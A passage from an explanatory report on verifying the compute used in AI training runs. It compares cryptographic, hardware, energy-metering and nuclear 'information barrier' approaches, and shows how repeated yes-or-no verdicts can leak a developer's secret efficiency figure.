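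Baker and colleagues had earlier estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the GPUs' arithmetic exactly repeatable, so that the developer can recreate any step on request. The team expects a proof of concept within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special-purpose chips.

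These figures are targets, not measurements of a working system. The design covers only the pre-training of models that use all their parameters for every token. It leaves out reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which now include many of the largest models. The taps also can't capture traffic inside a server.

The proposal still needs some trusted hardware. In its stronger version, the auditor owns the network taps, so the developer has to trust that they record only hashes. But a tap is much simpler than an AI chip, and both sides can examine it more thoroughly.

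Cankaya, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks no mutually trusted chip is needed. The sensors that Baker and colleagues describe would reduce the need for trusted hardware but not eliminate it. The verifier would estimate total computation from instruments such as power meters, and re-run parts of the declared work on a small, physically secured cluster. Both the instruments and the cluster could go into existing data centres without replacing any AI chips, but each side would still have to trust the cluster. Power use is also only a loose guide to computation, so some work could stay hidden.

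### Nuclear information barriers

Arms-control engineers have faced the same choice between a blurred record and a verdict. The radiation from a nuclear warhead can show an inspector that the warhead is genuine, but a detailed measurement also reveals design secrets. To solve this, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on devices called information barriers from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later jointly developed a prototype. In an information barrier, a detector and a small computer sit inside a closed box. The computer compares the measurement with agreed criteria, such as whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light.

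The box's owner may worry that it stores the measurement, and the inspector may worry that it always shows green. Engineers have responded by keeping the electronics simple, designing them jointly, and testing the box on material that both sides know. Inspectors can also pick at random which of several identical boxes to use and which to take apart.

Some of this would work for AI chips. A verifier could run a job of known size on randomly chosen chips and check that the guarantee processors counted it correctly. It could also send a few of the enclosures to its own laboratory.

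However, an information barrier measures one object for a short time while both sides watch. The example run would need 100,000 guarantee processors in the developer's building for months. They would also have to track a complicated calculation from chip to chip instead of comparing one measurement with a fixed standard.

Ansari argues that AI verification should follow the IAEA in aiming for tamper-evident hardware, which shows that someone has interfered with it, instead of hardware that nobody can break. This aim is more realistic when the opponent is a state, but it requires inspectors to visit and look for signs of tampering.

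### How much a series of verdicts reveals

A single yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit. But if the verifier can choose each new threshold after seeing the last answer, a few verdicts can reveal the total precisely.

The example run could have performed 7.8 × 10^26 operations at full efficiency. A curious verifier first asks whether the total was below half of that, then keeps halving the remaining range:

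| Question | Answer | Possible efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50%? | Yes | 0% to 50% |
| Below 25%? | No | 25% to 50% |
| Below 37.5%? | No | 37.5% to 50% |
| Below 43.8%? | Yes | 37.5% to 43.8% |
| Below 40.6%? | Yes | 37.5% to 40.6% |
| Below 39.1%? | No | 39.1% to 40.6% |
| Below 39.8%? | No | 39.8% to 40.6% |

Seven verdicts that each look harmless together reveal the secret 40% to within a percentage point. Asking the same question every day would also leak information, just as daily bin labels do.

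The two sides can prevent this by agreeing on the questions and dates in advance, and could also program the guarantee processors to stop after a fixed number of answers. Such a limit is harder to guarantee with flexHEG, because authorised parties can update the rules, and a new rule can contain a new question. Petrie and colleagues suggest that receipts might one day support claims about a model's architecture or training methods, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes requiring a set number of parties to approve each update. A developer would want to be sure that its rivals' governments could not reach that number by themselves.

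### A verdict backed by a blurred record

A verdict is hard to check from outside. If someone has broken into the guarantee processors, a forged "below the threshold" verdict looks exactly like a real one. A blurred record reveals more, but the verifier can compare it with other evidence, such as sales records for the chips, invoices for chip-hours and readings from the electricity company's meter.

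A developer might claim that its 100,000 chips sat idle for 90 days at 100 watts each, which would use about 22 gigawatt-hours. If the chips were really training at an average of 600 watts, they would have used about 130 gigawatt-hours, and the electricity bill would show that the claim was false. The same comparison could reveal chips missing from the record. It would be much less useful if the developer admitted its chips were busy but reported 12% efficiency instead of 40%, because the same energy use could fit either efficiency. A verdict from trusted hardware would help most in that case.

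The verifier could therefore ask for both a verdict and monthly figures. The guarantee processors would keep the detailed log sealed inside the data centre and release one verdict at the end of the run. The developer would separately report monthly chip-hours and energy use. A competitor who saw the chip-hours and an "above 10^26" verdict for the example run could work out how many chips the developer used and that their efficiency was above 13%, but little else about the run. If the verdict and the monthly figures were inconsistent, inspectors could open part of the log.

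*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares such a log to an aircraft's black box, which investigators read only after an accident. It also suggests letting regulators see logs after a fixed delay, when the secrets in them have lost some of their value. The delay would also let a verifier run an improved classifier over old logs, so a developer that evades today's classifier still risks exposure later.

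Storage should not be a problem. By the same proposal's estimate, a list of every kernel run on a chip would take about 10 kilobytes a second, which comes to 78 gigabytes over 90 days.

To stop the developer from rewriting the log, each chip could send the verifier a hash of the day's entries every evening. The hash would reveal nothing about the training run, but if anyone later changed an entry, the log would no longer match the hash. The hash can't show that an entry was true when the chip wrote it, so the verifier would still need hardware that protects the original reading.
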